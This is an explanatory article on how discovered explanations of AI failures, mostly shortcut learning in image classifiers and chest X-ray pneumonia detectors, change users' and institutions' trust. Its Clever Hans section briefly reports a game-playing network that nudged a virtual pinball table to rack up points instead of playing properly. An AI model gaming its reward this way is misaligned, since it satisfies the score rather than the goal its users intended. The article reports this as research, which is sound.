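# How discovered explanations of AI failures change public and institutional trust

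## What a failure explanation is and how a change in trust is measured

A failure explanation is a finding about why an artificial intelligence (AI) system goes wrong, not just that it does. These findings come from academics, hospital staff, journalists, accident investigators and the companies that build the systems. When the people who use, buy or regulate a system learn why it fails, their trust may move closer to the level the system warrants, collapse, or stay the same.

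In an invented case, a fruit packer trains an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, to tell bruised apples from sound ones. Most of the training photographs of bruised apples come from one camera, which prints the date in the corner. The program labels 96% of the packer's test photographs correctly, but its accuracy drops to 80% at a second plant, where about half the cameras print a date. When an engineer pastes a date onto photographs of sound apples, the program labels them bruised. It has learned some signs of bruising in the skin, but the date often outweighs them. The date is a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no proper connection with the task. Real image models have learned similar shortcuts.

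The packer could have learned all this in stages. The drop to 80% shows that the program fails, so the packer has reason to be cautious but doesn't know which labels to doubt. If someone then sorts the errors by camera, the packer also knows where the program fails and can send those photographs to a human inspector. It might still blame the lenses and pay to replace them. Only the pasted date shows why the program fails. Once the packer knows this, it can repair the program by cropping out the corner and training again, and it can predict errors on cameras that nobody has tried yet. It also knows that part of the original 96% came from reading the date.

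*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 34 explanation systems by Hoffman, who made a similar distinction by putting examples of failure and the diagnosis of failure in separate categories.

Many failure explanations come from interpretability, the research that finds out which inputs or internal computations produce a model's output. Its tools often explain one output at a time. For instance, a heat map colours the parts of a single apple photograph that most affected its label. Many such explanations come from a second, simpler model that approximates the first, and Afroogh and colleagues warn that the approximation is often unfaithful. It tends to be least accurate in borderline cases between two categories, where a user would most want help. A heat map with a bright corner is therefore only a clue about the whole model. To confirm it,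 the engineer has to show that the date in that corner shifts labels across many photographs, and that adding or removing it changes the result.

People usually receive an explanation of a single output along with the answer it supports, whereas they receive a failure explanation as bad news about the system. Evidence about how people react to explanations of single outputs therefore may not apply to failure explanations.

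### Scores and outside tests

Medical and other risk models usually output a number instead of a plain yes or no. A common measure of how well those numbers separate cases is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose a model that detects bruised apples gives three bruised ones scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two sound ones 0.5 and 0.2. It orders five of the six possible pairs of a bruised and a sound apple correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The number of false alarms a user will see can't be worked out from the AUROC alone, because it depends on the score at which the alarm goes off and on how common the condition is.

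External validation means testing a model on data from places that did not supply its training data. Developers usually hold back some of their own data for testing, but those data contain the same shortcuts as the rest, so a model that relies on those shortcuts will pass. The packer's 96% came from an internal test like this, and the second plant provided the external validation. A poor result on outside data does not identify the cause. The second plant might handle another variety of apple or light its conveyor belts differently.

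### Trust and reliance

Much of the vocabulary for trust in machines comes from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that predates today's AI. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is how far people act on a system's output, whatever they say about trusting it. Workload, time pressure and confidence in one's own skill can all make reliance differ from trust. An operator may trust a controller but have no time to switch it on, and a nurse may doubt an alarm but answer it because the ward's rules require it.

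Questionnaires are therefore a weak guide to behavior. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated reliance on an AI system correlated only moderately with how often they followed its recommendations (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI when they should. A user may rate a system highly simply because it tends to agree with them.

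Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is in each case. Lee and See drew calibration as a diagonal line on a graph of trust against capability, with overtrust above the line and distrust below it. Their example of overtrust is the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let a malfunctioning navigation system take the ship off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Their example of distrust is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the controllers' benefit.

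A packer who gives every label 80% confidence is right on average but doesn't know which labels to check. Lee and See therefore added two more properties. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and specificity is how closely that trust follows particular functions of the system or particular moments. A failure explanation should help most with specificity, since it can tie the fault to a feature users can see.

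Older experiments on industrial automation give some reason to expect this. Lee and See report that when a fault was permanent, trust declined until operators understood the fault and learned to accommodate it. A small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large, constant error did, and people kept relying on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. But an operator can work around a known, steady fault, whereas someone who learns what is wrong with a model cannot do so without being able to tell when the fault is active.

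A failure explanation may also harm trust. Lee and See separated three kinds of information that support trust: performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A failure explanation gives people new information about process, so it can lower their trust in a system even if its results have not changed. The manager of the packer's first plant, for example, may feel cheated even though the plant still gets its 96%.

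Trust collapse is a fall in trust that extends beyond a system's faulty outputs to its good ones, or to other systems. The packer's trust has collapsed if it now scraps the program and then rejects another supplier's sorting machine because it believes AI only reads the labels. Trust collapse is not inevitable. In the studies that Lee and See reviewed, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it.

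False reassurance occurs when an explanation raises trust in a system more than the system's performance justifies. For example, inspectors who hear that the engineers have "found the date problem" may treat the program as fixed even though nobody has retrained it.

### A worked example

Two percentages measure most of these changes: how often users follow the system's advice when it is correct, and how often they follow it when it is wrong. Suppose the program at the second plant labels 1,000 apples as bruised or sound, 800 correctly and 200 incorrectly, and inspectors see each label before making the final decision. The numbers below are invented.

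| Situation | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Gap in points | Right decisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the explanation | 90% | 80% | 10 | 760 |
| After a useful explanation | 88% | 30% | 58 | 844 |
| After a trust collapse | 30% | 25% | 5 | 390 |
| After false reassurance | 97% | 95% | 2 | 786 |

The gap measures how well the inspectors tell good advice from bad. It starts at 10 points, when the inspectors and the program together get 760 apples right, fewer than the 800 the program would get alone. From a useful explanation, the inspectors learn to look for a date in the corner. They then follow almost as much of the good advice as before and reject most of the bad, and the total rises to 844. Their overall rate of following advice falls from 88% to 76%, so a manager who tracked only that rate would record a loss of confidence and miss the improvement.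 In the collapse, they reject slightly more of the bad advice than this, but they also reject 560 correct labels.

With false reassurance, the inspectors have almost stopped distinguishing the program's right answers from its wrong ones, yet they make more right decisions than before. The program is right four times in five, so agreeing with it blindly usually leads to the right decision. Better results after an explanation therefore don't prove that trust is better calibrated.

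Something close to this happened in an experiment with used cars. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether asking prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI system that was right on 75% of the listings. One group saw only the overall advice. Another also saw the system's separate assessments of the photographs and the car's specifications, with a written explanation for each. People followed correct advice 67.8% of the time in the plain version and 77.4% in the full one, but they also followed more of the wrong advice, 64.6% compared with 56.2%. The share of right decisions rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, while the gap between how often people followed correct and wrong advice barely changed, from 11.6 to 12.8 points. The wrong-advice figures rest on only four listings per person, and the differences in overriding across the experiment's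 four versions were not statistically significant. Still, there is no sign in the data that the extra information helped anyone spot an error.

The gap can also mislead when reported alone, so a fair account includes the two agreement rates behind it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered factual questions with help from a language model. When the model's answers had no source links, adding an explanation raised agreement with correct answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and agreement with wrong ones from 78.2% to 82.8%. The gap was negative because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. It improved from -11 points to -4.6, but people accepted more wrong answers than they did without an explanation, and did so with more confidence.

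Ideally, a measure of trust would also include what people thought before they saw the advice, because someone who "follows" a correct label may have reached the same answer alone. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants therefore decided first, saw the advice and could then revise. This design lets researchers count how often people drop a wrong answer for correct advice, and how often they keep a right answer despite wrong advice. Hospitals and companies seldom collect such exact data. At best they have a log of accepted and rejected outputs, and for many of those the true answer is never known.

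### Institutions, and what changed their minds

The evidence for organisations is coarser still. Institutional trust is the willingness of hospitals, companies, courts and regulators to use, buy or permit a system, and it is measured by what they do. They may keep using the product, its maker may change or withdraw it, or a regulator may write a new rule. Each of these acts can have more than one reason. A hospital that keeps a model may trust it or may have three years left on the contract, and a company may withdraw a product because it was losing money anyway. The details of a response are more informative than its direction. A buyer that stops using a model only for the cases where it fails has done roughly what the inspectors did after the useful explanation. A buyer that accepts a plausible account of the fault and asks for no new test has been falsely reassured.

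Even a clear change in behaviour may not be caused by the explanation. Investigators usually publish a poor score and its cause together, and errors change trust even when no cause is given. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, showed 364 people a classifier that made at most one mistake in 14 images, and gave no reason for it. On a five-point scale, trust averaged 2.72 when a severe mistake came last and 3.35 when a mild one did, with the same accuracy in both cases. An experimenter can isolate the effect of the explanation by telling one group that a system fails and another group both that it fails and why. Outside the laboratory everyone tends to hear both, so researchers have to infer the explanation's effect from timing, the reasons people gave, and a judgement about what would have happened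 anyway.

Suppose the packer learned of the 80% score in March and of the printed date in June. If it cancelled its contract with the program's supplier in April, the explanation played no part. If it cancelled in July, the explanation may have been the reason, but a slow purchasing department could also have been acting on the March score. The packer's letter to the supplier may settle the matter if it mentions the date, though such letters aren't fully reliable, because organisations have legal and commercial motives for naming one reason over another. It also helps to know whether the packer was already planning to leave, and what it did with other products that scored as badly for no known reason. A repair that fits the cause, such as cropping the date out of the photographs, is better evidence of the explanation's influence than a cancelled contract, because the 80% score alone would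 give the packer no reason to make that repair.

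## Watermarks and textures in image classifiers

The fruit packer's date stamp has a real counterpart in PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers use to compare image classifiers. About a fifth of its horse pictures have a tag in small print near the bottom edge that credits the source, which went unnoticed for almost a decade. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) showed in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* that one classifier relied on this tag to recognise horses.

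Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. According to the review *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was responding to slight, unintended changes in his handler's posture and expression. Hiding the questioner's face tested this explanation. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) reports that Hans could not answer when he could not see the face. In machine learning, a Clever Hans effect is a correct output that a model reaches through a shortcut.

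### How researchers found the source tag

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a Fisher vector classifier with a deep neural network. The Fisher vector classifier is an older design that summarises the statistics of small patches of a picture. The network had already been trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of labelled photographs. They scored both by average precision, which is high when a model ranks the pictures that contain an object above those that don't. Across all 20 kinds of object tested, the network scored 72.1% and the Fisher vector classifier 60.0%. The network led by 34 points on dogs but by only about one on horses, 81.6% to 80.5%. In hindsight, the small gap on horses was a clue to a fault, but people have no reason to look for one when a model scores well.

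The researchers then made relevance maps, which are heat maps that divide a model's score among the pixels of a picture. The method starts from the score for "horse" and works backwards through the model, giving each unit a share proportional to its contribution. Suppose the score is 8, and two units in the last layer contributed 6 and 2. If three units in the layer below contributed to the first unit in the ratio 1:1:2, they receive 1.5, 1.5 and 3 of its 6. In symbols, Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ, where R is a unit's relevance and zᵢⱼ is unit i's contribution to unit j. The total stays at 8 in every layer, so the pixel scores add up to the original score.

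The maps highlighted the horse and rider for the neural network, but the lower left corner, where the tag was, for the Fisher vector classifier. When the researchers edited the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse. The corner also stood out when they averaged the maps for the whole horse category, so the tag mattered beyond a few selected pictures.

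Checking thousands of maps by eye is slow, so the team automated part of the work. Their procedure, Spectral Relevance Analysis, has four steps:

1. Compute a relevance map for every picture of interest.
2. Shrink the maps to one small, uniform size.
3. Group similar maps with a clustering algorithm.
4. Look for large jumps in the numbers that the algorithm produces (its eigenvalues), which indicate clearly separate groups, and give those groups to a person to inspect.

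The algorithm groups maps rather than photographs, so two pictures that look nothing alike can end up in the same group if the classifier used the same cue in both. The horse pictures formed four groups. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another, on hurdles and other show-jumping equipment. In the other two, it relied on the source tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other.

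The clustering also exposed a fault in the neural network, which until then had looked like the sounder model. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had padded oblong ones by repeating the border pixels. Around aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers had missed this when they inspected the maps for all 20 categories by hand. Anyone who had switched to the network because it ignored the source tag would have trusted it somewhat too much.

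Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that the Fisher vector design partly explains why the two models learned different rules from such similar pictures. That design divides a picture into areas and keeps separate statistics for each, so the model can easily use a mark that always appears in the same corner. The network had already learned from ImageNet pictures of zebras and other horse-like animals, so it had better cues available.

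*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) treats such failures as one general problem that affects image recognition, language processing, game-playing agents and the fairness of decisions, with parallels in animals. Training rewards a model for correct answers, and many different rules can produce the same correct answers on a given dataset. Researchers can tell these rules apart only by testing the model on pictures that separate the shortcut from the object, such as a horse without a tag or a car with one.

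A model can also find a shortcut in the rules of its task. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a network that played a pinball video game better than humans. Its relevance maps did not highlight the flippers. The network had learned to nudge the virtual table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a high-scoring switch indefinitely. On a physical machine, the same nudging would soon end the game. The network did earn its points under the video game's rules, so whether this counts as a failure depends on whether the user wanted a high score or skill at pinball.

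The researchers had trained the horse classifier themselves with a public toolkit to study it, so there was no product to withdraw. The finding gave other researchers a test case with a known answer, because a working explanation method should pick out the tag. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) used the horse pictures this way, and its method highlighted both the tag and the rider.

### Texture against shape

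Unlike a source tag, which has nothing to do with horses, the texture of an animal's skin is a good clue to what the animal is. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, reported that image classifiers rely on texture too much. They studied convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters across a whole picture and were then the standard design for image recognition. Many researchers believed that CNNs combined edges into parts and parts into whole shapes, roughly as people seem to do.

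To test whether image classifiers rely more on shape or texture, Geirhos and colleagues made cue-conflict images, in which the two point to different answers. They used style transfer, which applies the surface pattern of one picture to another, to give a cat the skin of an elephant, for example. They produced 1,280 such images in 16 categories from 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures. They used only source pictures that all four of their networks had classified correctly, so any network that labelled the altered cat "elephant" had already classified the original cat picture correctly.

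People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons. They were told that there was no right answer. Counting only answers that matched the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Many of the images were hard for both people and networks.

To test a fix based on their diagnosis, the researchers repainted every picture in ImageNet in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which left most outlines intact but made texture useless as a clue. After training on these pictures, called Stylized-ImageNet, the same ResNet-50 design classified by shape in 81% of its cue-conflict decisions, up from 22%. It was also more accurate on images with most kinds of distortion, but less accurate on blurred ones.

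The retrained network was less accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, scoring 60.2% compared with 76.1% for the standard version. Geirhos and colleagues raised accuracy to 76.7% by training on both collections and finishing with the ordinary one. This network was also better than the standard version at locating objects in the PASCAL VOC photographs, with a score of 75.1 compared with 70.7.

A further experiment showed why a network might rely on texture. Geirhos and colleagues tested a modified ResNet-50 that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to contain an object's outline. The correct label was among its top five predictions 70.0% of the time on ordinary ImageNet, but only 10.0% of the time on the stylised version. A network could therefore do well on the standard benchmark without learning whole shapes.

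### The texture explanation under revision

Seven years later, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) disputed the diagnosis in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. The project began as an attempt to compare models for everyday photographs with models for satellite images, according to *Rethinking how models "see"*, an article from BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where most of the team works. Cue-conflict images were unsuitable for this comparison because they exist only for everyday objects.

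Burgert and colleagues found several faults in the original experiment. The textures contained shape cues. The "bottle texture", for instance, was a picture of many bottles side by side, so it contained many bottle outlines. Style transfer also spread the texture over the background, so it covered more of the image than the shape did. The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape.

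Burgert and colleagues also objected to the logic of the test. A cue-conflict image shows which cue a network follows when two cues disagree, but in an ordinary photograph the cues agree. A network that favours texture when the cues conflict might still need shape to classify most ordinary photographs. They damaged one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted shape by cutting pictures into a grid of tiles and shuffling them, reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and removed colour by converting pictures to grey. Twenty people and a range of networks classified versions of the same 800 photographs, with the people this time choosing from a list of words instead of icons.

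The table shows some of Burgert and colleagues' results, as a percentage of each viewer's accuracy on undamaged pictures. CLIP is a model trained on pictures paired with text.

| Viewer | Shuffled, 3 × 3 tiles | Shuffled, 6 × 6 tiles | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
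| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 kept about four fifths of its accuracy when the texture was smoothed, but little more than a quarter when the image was shuffled in small tiles. Burgert and colleagues concluded that CNNs depend mainly on local shape, meaning the edges and parts of an object. They also found that training can change this dependence. With a modern training recipe, ResNet-50 kept more than twice as much of its accuracy under the 6 × 6 shuffle, although EfficientNet remained as fragile as the basic network.

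Their conclusion depends heavily on that one column. Smoothing the texture lowered the basic ResNet-50's accuracy slightly more than the 3 × 3 shuffle did. People, too, lost far more accuracy with the 6 × 6 shuffle than with any other change, which suggests that it destroys more of the picture. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods never fully remove a feature, and that shuffling adds artificial block edges that may lower a network's accuracy for reasons unrelated to shape.

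Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, objected mainly to comparing image changes that do unequal damage. They measured damage using a fixed set of image measurements that doesn't depend on the networks under test. For each version of the pictures, they calculated J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them, and defined damage as 1 − J(damaged)/J(clean). If J falls from 4 to 3, for example, the damage is 0.25. They then compared blurring, which reduces texture, with smooth warping, which disrupts shape, at equal levels of damage. All five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy under blurring than under warping, which again points to reliance on texture.

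This result does not simply restore the original claim. Jiang and colleagues replaced the shuffled tiles with a gentler distortion. At the first pair of settings they tried, before any matching, four of the five CNNs already lost more to blur than to the new distortion, so some of the reversal may come from the choice of distortion rather than the matching. Blur also removes some shape along with texture.

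Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) presented evidence against a strong texture bias in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. They asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in the original cue-conflict images. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, people's answers agreed at 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture, so many of the textures were unclear. When ImageNet networks could choose from their full list of labels, they named the shape in 4% of these images and the texture in 21%. When the researchers restricted the choice to a short list of categories, the figures rose to 20% and 30%. Even then, about half of the networks' answers matched neither cue, and a percentage that counts only matching answers leaves them out.

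Kim and colleagues also criticised measuring shape bias as a ratio. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same shape bias, 80%, as one that recognises 80% and 20%. The researchers made a new set of 6,000 images with clearer cues and scored each cue by how high the network ranked the correct label among all labels. ResNet-50's texture preference score was 0.77 on the old images and 0.49 on the new ones, which indicates almost no preference.

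As of late 2026, the narrow finding of 2018 still holds. On those hybrid images, networks usually follow texture and people usually follow shape. Whether CNNs depend more on texture in ordinary photographs remains unsettled, because the answer changes with how researchers damage the pictures. The success of the retraining doesn't settle it either. Burgert and colleagues cite earlier work which found that stylised training can make a network more robust without any help from shape bias, so the retraining could have worked even if the diagnosis behind it was wrong or incomplete.

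The explanation of the horse classifier is better supported than the one about texture because anyone can cut out the tag or paste it in without changing the rest of the picture, whereas removing all the texture from a cat also alters its edges. Failure explanations that name a discrete cue are easier to confirm, and users can learn from them exactly what to watch for.

A user who applied the texture explanation to every image model could make poor decisions. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for satellite images depend strongly on texture, which is reasonable when the task is to recognise fields or housing. Several of their medical models depended on colour, which is often a real sign of disease. Retraining such models to rely more on shape might remove information they need. The difference between the two versions of ResNet-50 also shows that an explanation can become outdated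 when a developer changes the training method, even if the model keeps its name.

Researchers have responded to the texture finding mainly by building tests and training methods around it. Kim and colleagues describe the cue-conflict images as the most widely adopted way to measure such biases, and researchers have kept using them since the challenge appeared. *The Shape of Events* (2026) uses them to compare nine versions of a network, one of which learned from Stylized-ImageNet. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning* (2026) presents a training method that penalises reliance on texture. On cue-conflict images, the method cut the share of texture answers from 55.1% to 29.7% and raised the share of correct shape answers from 19.1% to 29.8%. The rise in correct shape answers is more informative, since a network can give fewer texture answers without recognising any more shapes. After this training,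 the network still missed the shape in about 70% of the images.

### Shortcuts that pass from one model to another

The horse classifier's fault stayed within one model, but many current systems start from a foundation model, a large general model that other developers adapt to their own tasks. Foundation models often learn without human labels (unsupervised learning). Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, used relevance maps to look for shortcuts in such models. Since these models give no label to explain, the team's maps show which parts of two pictures led a model to treat them as alike.

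CLIP treated two pictures of garbage trucks as similar partly because both had a logo in the corner. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's training task, which was to match pictures with text from the internet. Writing inside a picture often helps with that. A medical version of CLIP also matched chest X-rays by their printed annotations. Two other foundation models did not respond to the logo, but in photographs of people holding fish, they responded to the people and hardly at all to the fish. The same data can therefore lead to different shortcuts depending on the training method, as with the two horse classifiers.

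The team measured the consequences by building a truck classifier on top of CLIP. Its accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5% when they put a logo on every picture, so that the logo no longer indicated a particular kind of truck. They then removed the internal features of CLIP that responded most to text. Accuracy with the logos rose to 85.0%, and accuracy on the original pictures did not fall.

They found a less visible shortcut in software that inspects manufactured goods. One simple program detected defects by comparing each new picture with pictures of sound products. The relevance maps showed that it relied partly on fine, grainy background detail unrelated to defects. The team then simulated a seemingly harmless upgrade by switching to a better method of shrinking the pictures, which smoothed the grain away. The share of defective items that the program missed rose from 4% to 26%. The explanation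 suggested blurring every picture before inspection so that the program couldn't use the grain. Under the new conditions, blurring raised the program's F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms, from 0.80 to 0.93.

These experiments show that a precise explanation can lead to an easy and effective repair, at least in the laboratory. Outlets such as heise online, in *Smart Hans effect*, brought the story to general readers, but someone who buys a truck classifier or an inspection system may not know which foundation model it contains, and so may not realize that the fault affects it. BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models* describes CLIP and similar models as a single point of failure for the products built on them. Kauffmann and colleagues add that a known flaw may remain in a foundation model because developers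 release new versions only at intervals and retraining is expensive. Until then, every company that builds on the model has to find and repair the fault in its own product.

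## Hospital markers in chest X-ray models

Chest X-rays carry marks like the source tag on the horse photographs. Technicians place a small metal token on the patient, which appears in the corner of the image and shows which side is left and which is right. The tokens often differ between hospitals, so they also reveal where an X-ray comes from. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) showed that a neural network can pick up these tokens and many fainter marks, and that differences between hospitals can inflate a pneumonia detector's test score.

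### Scores inside and outside the training hospitals

Zech and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from a patient-care network in Indiana. They rebuilt CheXNet, a pneumonia detector that other researchers had already tested on the NIH X-rays. They trained one version on the NIH X-rays, one on Mount Sinai's and one on both. They held back a fifth of the NIH and Mount Sinai patients for internal tests and used the Indiana X-rays only for external validation.

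| Training data | Outside test | Internal AUROC | External AUROC | Significant fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 0.750 | 0.695 | Yes |
| NIH | Indiana | 0.750 | 0.725 | No |
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 0.802 | 0.717 | Yes |
| Mount Sinai | Indiana | 0.802 | 0.756 | No |
| NIH and Mount Sinai | Indiana | 0.931 | 0.815 | Yes |

The models did significantly worse at outside hospitals in three of the five comparisons. The other two involve Indiana, where only 39 X-rays showed pneumonia. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the NIH model's AUROC there runs from 0.644 to 0.807, so a substantial drop in performance remains possible.

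False alarms give a better idea of what a clinic would notice. Zech and colleagues set each model's threshold to catch at least 95% of the pneumonia cases in each test. At those thresholds, the model trained on both sources wrongly flagged 29% of the X-rays without pneumonia in its internal test and 77% of those from Indiana.

That model's internal score of 0.931 was much higher than the others', but most of the advantage disappears when the two hospitals are scored separately. Within each hospital, it distinguished sick patients from healthy ones about as well as the model trained there, with an AUROC of 0.733 at NIH and 0.805 at Mount Sinai. But it scored higher in Indiana than the two single-source models, so the extra data may have helped it detect pneumonia, although the confidence intervals overlap.

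### Why the hospital is a useful cue

The explanation is that the two collections had different rates of pneumonia. Radiology reports indicated it in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of the NIH ones. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable scanners, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai X-rays also counted one as positive if the radiologist only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, so part of the difference may come from the labels rather than the patients.

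Some invented numbers show how a model can profit from such a difference. Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 100 X-rays, with 36 cases of pneumonia at A and 4 at B. A crude model gives every picture from A a score of 0.36 and every picture from B a score of 0.04. The 40 pictures with pneumonia and 160 without make 6,400 possible pairs:

- In 3,456 pairs, the sick patient is at A and the healthy one at B, so the model ranks them correctly.
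- In 2,688 pairs, both patients are at the same hospital and have the same score, which counts as half right.
- In 256 pairs, the sick patient is at B and the healthy one at A, so the model ranks them wrongly.

The AUROC is (3,456 + 1,344) / 6,400, or 0.75, although the model has no information about anyone's lungs. Its AUROC within each hospital is 0.5.

The real gap in pneumonia rates between the hospitals was wider, so the hospital was an even better predictor of pneumonia. Zech and colleagues ranked the NIH and Mount Sinai test X-rays using only each hospital's pneumonia rate and got an AUROC of 0.861. Neither single-source model had scored that high on its internal test, even though the models examined the X-rays themselves.

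To test whether the difference in disease rates caused the inflated scores, the researchers drew five samples of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every sample, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the researchers varied how those cases were split between the two hospitals. They then trained a new model on each sample.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Internal AUROC | AUROC in Indiana |
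|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the rates were equal, the model did about as well in Indiana as in its internal test. Each increase in the difference between the rates raised its internal score and lowered its score in Indiana. This experiment tests the cause directly, so it is stronger evidence than the original comparisons, in which the hospitals also differed in their patients, equipment and labels.

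### What a network can recognise in an X-ray

The models could use the hospital as a cue only if the X-rays revealed it. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify where an X-ray came from, and it correctly identified 99.95% of those from NIH, 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai and 95.59% of those from Indiana. Heat maps showed that the metal token influenced its predictions particularly strongly.

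The token was only one of many clues. The researchers divided each of 100 NIH X-rays into 49 regions and tested how well the network could identify the source from each region. On average, about 36 of the 49 regions were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. The researchers suggest that the network was responding to subtle differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their X-rays. Cropping out the token and retraining would therefore leave most of the clues in place.

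Training a model for a single hospital doesn't remove the problem either. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency department X-rays with no errors in 6,254 test pictures. The two departments used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency pictures with inverted colours, so that air looked white. The researchers noticed this only when they checked the pictures by hand. Pneumonia was also more common among the inpatients (41.1% compared with 32.8%), so a pneumonia detector could improve its predictions by recognising the department.

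These experiments show that a chest X-ray's source can be identified from the image, and that pneumonia detectors use some difference between sources when disease rates differ. They do not prove that the token influenced any particular diagnosis, because the network that identified hospitals was separate from the one that detected pneumonia.

Later accounts are sometimes more definite than the original study. *“Shortcuts” Causing Bias in Radiology Artificial Intelligence* (Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2023) cites Zech and colleagues for the statement that AI diagnoses pneumonia by using markers from portable intensive-care scanners instead of detecting the disease. Zech and colleagues had suggested only that a detector "could potentially learn" to use portable scanners as a cue. A reader who remembers only that "the AI was reading the marker" has a vivid explanation that is narrower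 and more certain than the evidence. Such a reader might also accept a product as repaired once its maker had masked the marker.

### COVID-19 and knee X-rays

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers built detectors from whatever X-rays they could find, often taking those of infected patients from one collection and comparison X-rays from another. In the example of hospitals A and B, this would put all the sick patients at A and all the healthy ones at B. A model could then score a perfect 1 just by recognising the hospital.

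DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, audited COVID-19 detectors for chest X-rays. Besides heat maps, they used generative networks to redraw X-rays to look more like those in the opposite category, then compared the versions to see what had changed. The methods pointed to features with no medical connection to the disease, including text labels on the images and how patients were positioned. The detectors appeared accurate on data like their training data but failed at new hospitals.

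The audit also led DeGrave and colleagues to warn that good results on outside data do not guarantee that a model relies on signs of disease. For example, doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so the tube often appears in X-rays that show the condition. A model that relies on tubes could pass a test at any hospital where doctors use this treatment, yet miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. Banerjee and colleagues describe a detector, trained on public chest X-rays, that missed collapsed lungs when the tube was absent.

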